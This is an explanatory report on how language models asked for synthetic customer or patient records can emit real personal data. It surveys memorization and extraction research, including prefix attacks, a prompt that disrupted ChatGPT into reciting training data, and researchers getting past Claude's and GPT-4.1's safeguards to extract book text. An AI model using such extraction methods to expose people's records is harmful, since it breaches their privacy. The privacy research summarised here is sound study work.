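# When a Request for Realistic Synthetic Records Produces Real Ones

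## What people ask for, and where a generated record can come from

A synthetic record, such as a row in a customer table or a patient note, is generated to look like real data but should not describe a real person. Software developers have used synthetic records for decades and can now request them from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model often makes up the details. Sometimes a detail belongs to a real person, either by coincidence or because the model drew on that person's real record.

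A developer might ask a model for 20 fake customers, each with a name, an address and a phone number, to test a sign-up form. Someone else might ask for 20 realistic entries from a named clinic's patient list.

The customer request is routine software work. *Generative AI to Generate Test Data Generators* (Baudry, Etemadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a banking application, which developers cannot test with actual customers' names and addresses. Programmers have long had libraries, called fakers, that generate such data. The first, Data::Faker, was released for Perl in 2005 and produced company details, dates, email addresses, people's names, phone numbers and US street addresses. Writing a good faker takes local knowledge: a French mobile number has to begin with 06 or 07, and in many Spanish-speaking countries a person has two family names. Baudry and colleagues therefore tried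 OpenAI's GPT-4 on 63 prompts in eight languages. One of their sample prompts is a request, in Chinese, for ten fake addresses in Wuhan to test a social security system. GPT-4 did well in widely used languages and badly in Sinhalese, where it often produced tourist attractions that do not exist. That is a defect in a travel application, although a tester who needs home addresses wants ones that do not exist.

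Other people have the same need. In Birchtree's *The empowering nature of a general interface*, a blogger describes giving ChatGPT a screenshot of a mock-up with a dozen text fields and asking it to fill them with data for a car mechanic in the Chicago area, with a person and a business that seemed to belong together. Anthropic's *Generate synthetic test data for your prompt template* (2024) advises developers to have Claude invent inputs for testing a prompt when they have no real ones or can't use them for privacy reasons. The prompt behind *Privasis* (2026), a large collection of invented private documents, consists mostly of blank fields such as last name, citizenship, ID number, passport number, phone number and email. The researchers supply a first name from a US database of Social Security applicants, and the model fills in the rest.

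These are schema-only requests, in which the user names fields and formats but no real person, organisation or document. For example, "a mechanic near Chicago" narrows the format without identifying a particular mechanic.

The clinic request is source-tied, meaning that the user wants records resembling those of a named person, organisation, document or dataset. The clinic has an actual patient list, so the generated entries could match real ones. If the model has never seen the list, it can only invent entries under a real clinic's name. If it has seen the list, in training or in a file attached to the conversation, the most realistic entries it could give are the patients' actual records.

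A source-tied request can still be legitimate. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that wants outside researchers to study how its treatments turn out, and would rather share synthetic records than real ones. Data that only matches the layout of the hospital's records may be good enough to stress-test a pipeline for loading them. It is much less useful to a researcher, who needs the relationships between treatments and outcomes in the private data. This is why people give real records to models. According to *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026), prompting a model without private data avoids exposing that data to the model, but the output often imitates the data poorly.

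The demand for realism can bring real data into a project that began with none. For *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (2025), researchers used a Python faker to create imaginary patients for testing software that removes identifying information from medical scans. Some of that software distinguished the fake addresses from real ones and ignored them, so the researchers gave the imaginary patients real addresses from public datasets.

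### How a language model writes a record

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It may always pick the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. More often, it draws at random, favoring more likely tokens. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) drew each token from the 40 most likely. Unless a developer adds a search tool or a filter, no step in this loop checks whether a person exists or whether a phone number is in use.

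The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, a developer runs an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjusts the weights to make each next token in the text more probable. In fine-tuning, a developer continues training an existing model on a smaller, often private dataset. In both cases the weights mostly absorb general patterns, such as the layout of an email or the length of a phone number, but they can also absorb particular sequences, which is called memorization.

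The difference is one of probability. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If each of the last seven digits of a phone number is one token, a model that has learned only the format gives each digit a probability of roughly 1 in 10, so it generates any particular number about once in ten million tries. If the training text contained one number hundreds of times, always after the same name, the model might assign 0.9 to each correct digit when given that name. It would then generate the full number in about 48% of tries (0.9 to the seventh power). These figures are made up for illustration, but researchers look for this kind of gap.

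*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) defines a training sequence as memorized if the model gives it a higher probability than its predictability explains, judging by similar text that was not in the training data. The comparison is needed because text that is easy to guess can get a high probability without being memorized. Extraction means getting the model to output a sequence it has memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) makes the same distinction, placing memorization inside the model and extraction in its output. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested for both at once by giving models the words that came before an email address, phone number or IP address in a web document and checking whether greedy decoding reproduced it exactly. An innocent request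 for sample data can also cause extraction without anyone intending it.

### Four origins

A generated record, or any one field in it, can have four origins.

The model may invent the record, but models tend to reuse certain names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write tens of thousands of stories and found that the same few names, such as Elara and Elias, kept recurring. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. This figure is for fiction and may not carry over to customer lists, but it suggests that a model's inventions are less varied than they look. If models repeat phone numbers as they do names, one real subscriber's number could appear in many generated records.

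An invented value may also match a real person by chance, and the likelihood depends on the field. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a research competition, used fake biographies with Social Security numbers from a range beginning with 900, which the US, by policy, never assigns. Each home address combined a street address from one state with a city and postal code from another, so that the result would not exist. But the phone numbers were ten random digits, which could match a real number, and the email addresses had the form firstname_lastname@me.com, which uses a working Apple mail domain.

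Personal information is data that identifies a person or can be traced to one, alone or combined with other data. A matching name alone usually matters little because many people may share it, but even a common name probably identifies someone when it appears with a birth date and a street. Direct identifiers are not always necessary. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which models inferred personal attributes from contextual clues.

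The third origin is recall, where the value comes from text the model memorized in pretraining or fine-tuning. Schema-only requests can still trigger it. When Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-J-6B, an older model, only blank email headers, it returned some real addresses from its training data, along with far more that were not. Recall is also hard to distinguish from a lucky guess. Makhlouf and colleagues note that a model can produce a real address by following a pattern such as first.last@enron.com, without having copied it. Recall matters more after fine-tuning because the data is often private. If the hospital in Amin and colleagues' example fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes and then generates new notes with it, text that was never public influences every output.

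The fourth origin is copying from the model's input, which requires no memorization. The company that runs a chatbot usually puts a system message before the conversation, with instructions the user may not see, and the software may add passages from connected files. Users can also paste in records, called in-context examples, for the model to imitate or rewrite. Any of this text can reappear in the model's answer. Anthropic's guide includes a prompt for users who supply examples, and it instructs Claude to write something from the same distribution but "sufficiently different from the examples", which it calls "a tricky balancing act".

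When a model copies from its prompt, the data owner can know exactly what is at risk. In *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025), researchers put three real documents and a list of their sensitive values into each prompt, then gave the tokens of those values a low or zero probability during generation. A name that the annotators left off the list can still appear in the output. Nobody can make such a list for everything a model memorized in pretraining.

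One record can mix origins, for instance an invented name with a recalled phone number, and the reader cannot tell which is which. Amin and colleagues distinguish true disclosures from phantom disclosures. If a real subscriber's phone number appears in generated data, it is a true disclosure when it appears because the system learned from or was shown that subscriber's data. It is a phantom disclosure when the number would have appeared even if the system had never seen that data.

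A phantom can arise because the system has learned that most customers share an area code, which makes the numbers it generates there more likely to match real ones, or because it learned the ten-digit format before it saw any customer data. Amin and colleagues also list a less obvious cause, model contamination. A patient's number may be both in the hospital's files and on a public web page in the model's pretraining data. If the model then outputs the number, it can be a phantom with respect to the hospital's files and a true disclosure of the web page, so the label depends on which dataset the auditor is asking about.

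### Who can be harmed, and what refusal costs

The obvious victim of a true disclosure is the person whose data appears, and the problem is older than computers. The US Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth* describes a wallet manufacturer that put a sample card in each wallet in 1938. An executive decided to print the real number of his secretary, Hilda Schrader Whitcher, on the card. Although the card was half the normal size, printed all in red, and marked "specimen", over 40,000 people reported the number as their own over the years. The agency voided the number and issued Whitcher a new one, and the FBI came to her door. An invented number also caused trouble in 1962, when a woman in Utah insisted that the made-up number on the cover of the agency's 1940 pamphlet was hers.

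Strangers can be harmed even when no file has leaked. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, reports on Fernando, a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 that were meant for businesses. Where he could check, the number had mostly come from Google's Gemini Flash, and in one case from ChatGPT. One woman lost some privacy too, because she asked him about a laser treatment for a symptom of menopause with her name and photo showing. *ChatGPT gave out my address and phone number* (Gizmodo, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that a software developer in Israel began getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. The people who contacted these men wanted a business's details, not test data, but a wrong number in a test database can cause the same harm. A developer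 who loads 20 fake customers and then tests the text-message reminders may be texting 20 strangers, whether the model recalled their numbers or made them up.

A model harms an organisation when it repeats that organisation's confidential file. Suppose a company connects its customer database to an assistant, and an employee asks for a few sample customers to show a supplier. If the assistant copies real rows and the employee shares them, the company and the employee both breach confidentiality, even though the employee believed the rows were fake. This also harms the customers in those rows.

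This does not mean that models should refuse such requests. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is over-refusal, and here it could backfire, because a developer who cannot get fake customer records may be tempted to test with real ones. Refusal would matter little for a plain table of names and numbers, which faker libraries can still produce, but it would matter more for text they produce badly, such as a coherent patient note or a realistic customer complaint. Privacy research needs such text as well: the SemEval organisers had a model write their fake biographies to study how to make models forget sensitive content. A model can also reduce the risk while fulfilling the request. In the sample output of Anthropic's guide, for example, Claude gave an imaginary shop an email address ending in .example, which internet standards reserve for illustrations.

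## Experiments that recover memorized records from general-purpose models

To show that a model has memorized a record rather than guessed something similar, researchers need to compare its output with the original. They can give the model the beginning of a document from its training data and check whether it produces the rest, or they can let it write freely and search the output for training text. Completing a document is the more sensitive test, but free writing is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot for 20 sample customers.

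### Completing a known document

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A researcher splits a 100-token passage from the training data in half and prompts the model with the first 50 tokens, the prefix. If the model's next 50 tokens exactly match the second half, the suffix, the passage counts as extracted. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, and a model is extremely unlikely to produce the same 38 words by accident.

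The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) calls memorized text "discoverable" if a model reproduces it when prompted with its own training text, and "extractable" if someone can retrieve it without having that text. A model can have a lot of discoverable memorization that an ordinary user would never come across.

Because most companies keep their training data private, researchers usually run the prefix test on open models. Many choose Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens. To test Pythia for memorized personal information, Subramani and colleagues ran detection software over the Pile, checked 1,750 of its hits by hand, and kept the 483 that really were email addresses, IP addresses or US phone numbers. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text that came before each item. The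 largest model they tried, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the 483 items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

The rate depended heavily on the kind of data. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses (42 of 214) and 14.2% of the IP addresses, but under 5% of the phone numbers. The phone figure is rough because it rests on only 6 matches out of 142. The model reproduced area codes about five times as often as whole phone numbers. A generated customer record with a real area code and seven invented digits does not expose any particular person, though it may hint at where someone in the training data lives.

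The standard test for memorization is all or nothing, so a near miss counts as safe. In the 2026 paper *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri argue that this understates the risk. In their example, a training document reads "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Prompted with the words before the number, the model outputs nine zeros, which the standard test scores as a failure to extract. But if someone corrects the first digit to 1, the model produces 23 456 by itself before making another mistake. After a second correction, to 7, it finishes with 89. Chen and Shokri call the number of corrections k (two in this example) and the length of the suffix n (nine digits here). Exact memorization is the case where k is zero.

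By this measure, Chen and Shokri found that about 90% of training sequences were partly memorized. That figure probably includes a lot of text that the model simply predicts well, since any fluent model will get some of the next ten tokens right in an ordinary English sentence. More worryingly, they recovered some sequences that had one or two errors in ten tokens. They did this by comparing the model's token probabilities with those of a second model and favoring tokens to which the first gave an unusually high probability. The method required over 100 tokens of real text and access to the probabilities, which people chatting with a model don't normally see. But random sampling will also sometimes pick the right token at exactly the point where greedy decoding goes wrong, and this is more likely to happen at least once when someone asks for hundreds of records.

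### Letting the model write freely

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known of these experiments, described in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third had no prompt, a third had no prompt but extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and a third began with a snippet of 5 to 10 tokens from the web.

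Nobody could check 600,000 samples by hand, so the team ranked them by how likely they were to be memorized. Their starting point was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Memorized text should have low perplexity, but so does predictable text, such as a repeated sentence. The team therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure, for example the perplexity under a smaller GPT-2 or the compressed size under zlib, a file-compression program. If GPT-2 gives a text a high probability but zlib can't compress it much, the text is probably neither repetitive nor easy to guess, so memorization becomes the more likely explanation.

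The researchers combined three ways of sampling with six ways of ranking to make 18 lists, then picked 100 samples from near the top of each. Web searches and OpenAI's checks against the training data confirmed that 604 of these 1,800 samples were memorized. Most were news stories, log files, licenses and the like. Forty-six were non-news texts containing people's names, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private people.

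Carlini and colleagues found 604 memorized texts among the 1,800 GPT-2 samples they inspected. Those 604 are about 0.1% of everything the model generated, but the true number must be higher because they did not inspect the rest. They chose samples that looked memorized, so the one-in-three success rate is not the chance that an ordinary output is copied. Still, GPT-2 produced the copied texts without anyone naming the people in them. Carlini and colleagues note that honest use can also produce memorized text, and they report finding at least one memorized training example among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

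Some of the outputs combined pieces of different documents. In one, GPT-2 generated a news article that blamed a real 2013 murder on a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. A synthetic patient note could similarly join one real person's name to another's diagnosis. A search for copied passages might miss both errors because each copied fragment would be short.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) applied free generation to ChatGPT, a commercial product. An unusual prompt disrupted its chat behavior, after which it sometimes output training text. Of 15,000 outputs the researchers labeled, 16.9% contained memorized personal information. Among the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, the information was real in 85.8%.

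Other tests found a far lower share of real records. When Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model, with sentences that lead up to an email address, it wrote on average 1,632 different strings per run that looked like addresses, but only 27 of them were in the email archive the team checked against. An earlier study with the same model and prompts had reported 245 addresses without making that check. A reader can therefore infer very little about where an address came from by how realistic it looks, and extraction claims need to be checked for false positives. The ChatGPT result came from an attack that pushed the model into reciting, whereas GPT-Neo was mostly making addresses up. A normal request for sample data is probably much more like the GPT-Neo test, although no one can tell from the output.

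### What makes a record more likely to come back

Repetition in the training data matters most in determining whether a model reproduces a record. Makhlouf and colleagues tested seven open models trained on the Pile, which includes a large archive of emails from the American energy company Enron. They collected 315,000 outputs in 63 runs and searched them for email addresses from the archive. The table groups the addresses by how often each occurs in the training data.

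| Occurrences in the training data | Addresses | Recovered in at least one run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The share of phone numbers recovered followed the same curve, rising from 1.4% of those that occurred once to 26.3% of those that occurred at least 46 times. Someone who isn't famous can still end up in the bottom row, because an address in an email signature appears in every message its owner sends and in every reply that quotes one.

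A model can memorize text that repeats within a single document. Carlini and colleagues found a web page that listed the same links many times, and used it to see how many repeats GPT-2 needed to memorize a link. The largest version reproduced every link they checked that occurred 33 times or more, and neither of the two that occurred 17 times. Removing duplicate web pages from the training data would leave such a page unchanged.

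Researchers disagree about whether models memorize records they have seen only once, which would include many of the most sensitive ones. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) resumed training Pythia models, mixing their own sequences into the data, and concluded that word-for-word memorization needs a non-trivial amount of repetition. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) studied long, complex sequences that appeared only once in a model's training data. Many of those the model memorized stayed memorized. Others seemed not to be memorized at first but surfaced later in training, although the model never saw them again. Small random changes to the weights could also bring them out.

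These findings conflict less than they appear to. Whether a model reproduces a record usually seems to depend on how often the record was repeated in training, and the three addresses in the top row of the table are consistent with rare exceptions. Even those three may be lucky guesses that follow the company's usual address pattern. But the ICLR result means that if a developer prompts a model for a record, gets nothing, and then trains the model further, the earlier test no longer shows that the model won't produce the record.

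Larger models tend to reproduce more memorized records. The Pythia models show this clearly because they differ only in size. When Makhlouf and colleagues prompted them with blank email headers, the 160-million-parameter model returned 6 real addresses per 5,000 prompts. The 1.4-billion-parameter model, nine times the size, returned 263, about 40 times as many. The larger model wrote more addresses, and a larger share of them were real, at 4.1% against 0.3% for the smallest Pythia. Other tests found exceptions. Subramani and colleagues found that the rate for phone numbers did not rise steadily with size, and in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, the 14-billion-parameter Phi 4 reproduced no more book text than models around half its size. Today's commercial models are much larger than any of these, but their developers choose and filter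 the data differently, so extending the trend to them would be a guess.

The third factor is how much of the original text the prompt contains. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first few digits of pi, it continued correctly for 25 digits. When they put the words "pi is" in front, it got 799 right. They had found 273 memorized texts by starting from short web snippets. GPT-2 reliably reproduced none of these from the same snippet, but it reproduced nearly all of them when given everything that preceded the memorized part in the original document. Subramani and colleagues also got closer matches from longer prefixes, although as few as 10 tokens produced some overlap.

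### Why changing the data changes who is exposed

A record's risk of being reproduced depends on what else is in the data as well as on how often the record was repeated. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted Enron email addresses, each exactly once. They then gave the model 25,000 ten-token snippets of ordinary web text and counted how many of the inserted addresses appeared in its output. Because the snippets were unrelated to the addresses, this was free generation, not the prefix test.

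The researchers first fine-tuned ten models, starting with a tenth of the addresses and adding another tenth for each successive model. With random sampling, the model trained on half the addresses returned 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them returned 283, about five times as many for twice the data. The addresses in the first tenth also became easier to extract as others were added, by a factor of up to about 7.5, even though those addresses had not changed. One probable reason is that a model trained on more addresses generates addresses more readily, which gives each one more chances to appear.

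Borkar and colleagues removed every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the 25,000 prompts. The removed addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did. The team had to do this four times before the same prompts returned nothing. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether ordinary variation between training runs explained this, the team trained five more models on the full data, and these revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a removal. The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity in the original model, so they seem to have been close to the threshold before the removals.

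Some email addresses also became extractable only after the model had gone on to train on other data. These made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses in some settings. An address like john.mccarthy@gmail.com tended to surface after later training text had contained overlapping fragments, such as the same first name. The team found 177 such cases. When they deleted the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, all but 10 of the 177 addresses stopped appearing.

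If a company deletes one person's data at her request and retrains without it, someone else's email address may become easier to extract. A model that passes an extraction test may also fail it after training on a new batch of customer emails, which matters especially to organisations that fine-tune models on private records to generate synthetic ones. Borkar and colleagues studied only email addresses and mostly one old model, though they also saw addresses surface later in Llama and Gemma models. The effects may well differ in size for other data and models.

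### Commercial chatbots and ordinary requests

The prefix test works poorly on chatbots because they are trained to hold a conversation, so they tend to comment on half a paragraph rather than continue it. This training makes memorization harder to detect but doesn't remove it. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested for memorization in four commercial models, all since superseded: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They supplied the opening sentence or two of a published book, asked for the continuation, and then kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied, but the researchers first had to get past the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1.

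One team measured how much of a book it could extract from each of four models, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words as a share of the book's length. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it recovered 95.8% from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. These were the team's best results. Most of the books it tried were ones that earlier work had found heavily memorized in another model, and most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. When researchers tested 13 open models on passages drawn at random from a large book collection, average extraction rates were low.

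Unlike a bestselling novel, a customer's entry in a shop's database usually does not appear online in many copies, so the book experiments are weak evidence of how many personal records a commercial model can recite. They do show that chat training and output filters do not make recitation impossible.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured how much existing text chat models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as letters, tutorials, reviews and short stories, and compared the answers with about 10 terabytes of web text, looking for exact matches of at least 50 characters. These matches made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. Real conversations from two public collections gave similar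 rates.

Much of this was stock phrasing that two people might easily write independently. To see how much, Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on human-written text, and the typical human story or explanation contained no match. They also compared news articles about events from before and after the models' training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which points to memorization. Long copies were rare, with a match of 100 characters in about 2.5% of answers and a match of 1,000 in about 0.01%. Tutorials were among the types of text with the most copying, and most of the longest copies contained code or configuration files. Telling the models not to reproduce existing text reduced the average overlap, from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama models, but copies of 600 to 700 characters still occurred occasionally.

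This study's search could miss a real person's details in a synthetic record, because a name, phone number and email address together often fit into fewer than 50 characters. Lowering the 50-character minimum would not help much, since short strings often match by accident.

### The few experiments that asked for sample data

Few of these studies asked a model for sample data. Most supplied real text, let the model write about anything, or attacked it. The blank-header test by Makhlouf and colleagues comes closest to a schema-only request, because its prompt contained only an email's empty fields. In 5,000 tries, GPT-J-6B, the largest model they tested, returned on average 374 different real addresses from the Enron archive and 76 real phone numbers. The real addresses were 7.5% of all the addresses it wrote. Since the team checked only against Enron, some of the rest may have belonged to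 real people too.

They then tried prompts made from the first twelve words of real training emails. This raised the number of phone numbers from 76 to 180 but barely changed the number of addresses, from 374 to 413. For three of the smaller models, the blank header produced more addresses than the real text. They think this is because a blank header looks like the start of the training emails, so it already acted as a kind of prefix. Sentences that lead up to an address, which sound more like something a person would write, returned only 114 addresses. It is hard to know how well these numbers apply to current chatbots, because GPT-J continues text and does not follow instructions, and its training data includes Enron's emails in bulk.

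The evidence on source-tied requests comes from tables. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) worried that models might do well on standard datasets because they had already seen the answers. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for rows from ten named datasets. Their prompts used example rows from other datasets to show the kind of answer they wanted, so any accurate detail about the named dataset had to come from training. For a public table of California house prices, GPT-3.5 generated rows with realistic values, and the relationships between the columns closely matched those in the real data.

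The team also ran a version of the prefix test, in which they supplied the first few rows of a file and asked for the next ones. Both models reproduced the opening rows of all seven freely downloadable tables. For four of these, including the Titanic passenger list, at least one model could also complete rows from the middle of the file. Neither model reproduced rows beyond the opening of the other three, although both matched the statistics of two of them, the California house prices and a table of American incomes. A companion paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), shows GPT-4 continuing the income table for seven rows that exactly match the original.

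Results differed for three datasets. One was a pneumonia dataset that its owners had never put on the internet, and neither model could give even its column names. Another came out after most of the models' training data. The third was a set of credit records downloadable only after accepting a usage agreement. The models gave its correct column names and plausible rows, but they got the relationships between columns wrong and reproduced no real rows. To a user asking for sample credit records, this output would have looked much like the output for tables the models had memorized.

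*Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) later tested GPT-4o on a public table of heart patients. The model recovered the column names and wrote realistic rows, which the researchers took as a sign of memorization. This is weaker evidence than a repeated row, because column names don't identify any patient.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used a known method of generating synthetic training data for other models. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed layout. When a user gives an open model only the opening of that layout, with no question in it, the model writes a question and often an answer too. Barbero and colleagues did this a million times with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its training data, and looked for the training example closest to each output. Many outputs were near copies. One reproduced a math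 problem, its correct answer and nearly all of its explanation, and differed mainly in the numbers used for the four wrong multiple-choice answers.

A character-by-character comparison gave that pair a similarity score of 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for near copies, while a measure based on meaning gave it 0.99. The team estimates that character matching misses at least nine in ten near copies. This is the clearest case of people asking for synthetic data and getting training data back, but the copied material was math problems and similar exercises, not personal records. Similarity in meaning is also the wrong test for a phone number, because changing one digit makes it someone else's. The method requires control over the prompt's layout, which companies don't normally give users of closed models.

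These experiments suggest that a request comes closer to the prefix test the more of a real document it supplies. A request for 20 customers with names, email addresses and phone numbers supplies almost nothing, and one that names a published dataset supplies more. Someone who pastes in the first three rows of a customer file, or the first paragraph of a patient's note, and asks for more of the same is more or less repeating the researchers' experiment without meaning to extract anything. If the file was in the training data, its real next row may be among the most probable continuations.

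An empty template can also be part of a real document, as the blank email headers showed, and a form that only one hospital uses might point a model to that hospital's records more narrowly than the user realizes. How often this happens in practice is unclear. People ask chatbots for sample records in plain language, and *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* cites recent work reporting that how much text a model has memorized word for word does not necessarily predict what plain-language questions will draw out of it.

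## Telling a memorized record from a chance match

Suppose a model returns 20 sample customer records and one of the phone numbers turns out to be real. The model may have memorized it, or it may have made up a number that somebody happens to have. To judge which is more likely, it helps to know how often made-up numbers belong to someone.

### How often an invented value is real

A US phone number has a three-digit area code, a three-digit exchange and four more digits. The exchange can't start with 0 or 1, and it can't be one of the eight service codes such as 911. That leaves 792 exchanges of 10,000 numbers each, or 7.92 million numbers per area code. If half of those were in use, a model that picked 20 at random would include about ten real subscribers' numbers without having memorized anything. The chance that all 20 would be unused is about one in a million.

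The figure of one half is only an illustration, but it is realistic. According to *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026), from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, people and businesses were using about 3.89 million numbers in Buffalo's area code, 716, at the end of 2024, or 49% of the possible total. In 347, one of New York City's codes, they were using about 6.33 million, or 80%, so 20 random numbers there would include about 16 real ones. In 274, a Wisconsin code that opened in 2023, only about a thousand numbers were in use, so an invented number would almost never be real. Nationwide, about 1.04 billion numbers were in use, so ten random digits, the format of the phone numbers in SemEval's fake biographies, would match a working US number about one time in ten.

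Even a match with one company's own customer list is weak evidence if the model generated many phone numbers. If a shop has 40,000 customers in one area code, a random number in that code has about a 0.5% chance of belonging to one of them. Among 20 generated numbers, the chance of at least one match is about 10%, and 1,000 would produce about five matches on average.

A full record is different because several fields have to match the same person. Suppose a region has 3 million residents who share an area code, and a model invents a name, a street, a birth date and a phone number independently. The invented name matches a given resident's 1 time in 10,000, the region has 5,000 equally likely streets, and birth dates are spread over about 25,000 days, or nearly 70 years. The phone number matches a given resident's 1 time in 7.92 million. Multiplying these made-up but plausible figures gives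 the following.

| Fields that match | Chance for one given resident | Expected matches among 3 million residents |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 in 10,000 | 300 |
| Name and street | 1 in 50 million | 0.06 |
| Name, street and birth date | 1 in 1.25 trillion | about 1 in 400,000 |
| Name, street, birth date and phone number | about 1 in 10 quintillion | about 1 in 3 trillion |

An invented name will usually belong to a real person, and so will about 6% of invented combinations of name and street. A match on all four fields is practically impossible by chance, so it would almost certainly mean the model copied the record from its training data or prompt.

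Real fields are not independent, because first names go in and out of fashion and families live together. But even if this made a full match a thousand times likelier, the chance would still be about 1 in 3 billion. The company's email addresses are a more serious exception if they all follow the pattern first.last, because a matching address then adds almost no evidence beyond the matching name.

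### Clues in the prompt

A prompt can also make a match more likely. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the prefix test on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, giving models the 100 tokens that came before each one in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 527 email addresses and 118 phone numbers, about 1.1% and 0.2% of those tested.

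Luo and colleagues then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt, dividing the length of the longest run of characters the two shared by the length of the answer. The average overlap was 85% for phone numbers the model reproduced and 18% for those it didn't. Many of the successes came from prompts that contained a fax number or a nearby extension, so the model had to guess only the last digit or two. When they counted only items with little overlap, the success rate dropped to almost zero in every language.

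They also tried plain requests such as "Please list some personal email addresses", which closely resemble a schema-only request for sample data. They collected 20,000 outputs per language for each kind of data and found very few real matches.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies mostly mistook answers guessed from clues in the prompt for memorization. Their results are good evidence that a correct answer doesn't prove memorization when the prompt contains most of that answer. They are weaker evidence that the models had memorized almost nothing, because excluding answers that overlap heavily with the prompt also excludes any address that a model memorized but could have guessed from the person's name.

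### Comparing with text the model has never seen

Counting possible values works for phone numbers, since a model that has learned only the format assigns them all about the same probability. It doesn't work for a sentence in a patient note, where some continuations are far more predictable than others. For such text, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* proposes a matched comparison between how often the model reproduces training text and how often it reproduces similar text that was not in its training data and that it can't have memorized.

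A deliberately silly experiment in the paper shows why the second measurement matters. The team gave a chat version of OLMo 2 passages and told it to repeat them word for word. It exactly reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages published after that data ended. It was copying from the prompt in both cases, so the 70.1% isn't evidence of memorization, though it might look like it on its own.

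In a serious test, the passages under suspicion are called candidates and the unseen ones are called controls. The researcher picks both in the same way, from the same source and with the same format and length, and prompts the model identically for both. Each passage's score is the probability that the model gives it after its prompt. The researcher then calculates a p-value for each candidate s, using N controls:

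p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

The researcher adds the candidate to the controls and calculates the p-value, the fraction of the combined group that scores at least as high as the candidate. A small p-value means that the model rarely assigns unseen text as high a probability as it assigns the candidate.

Suppose four of 5,000 controls score at least as high as the candidate. The p-value is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. If the researcher chose a false-positive rate of 0.1% beforehand, the candidate passes, and the researcher can say that the model memorized it. With this many controls, a candidate has to score higher than the fifth-highest control to pass.

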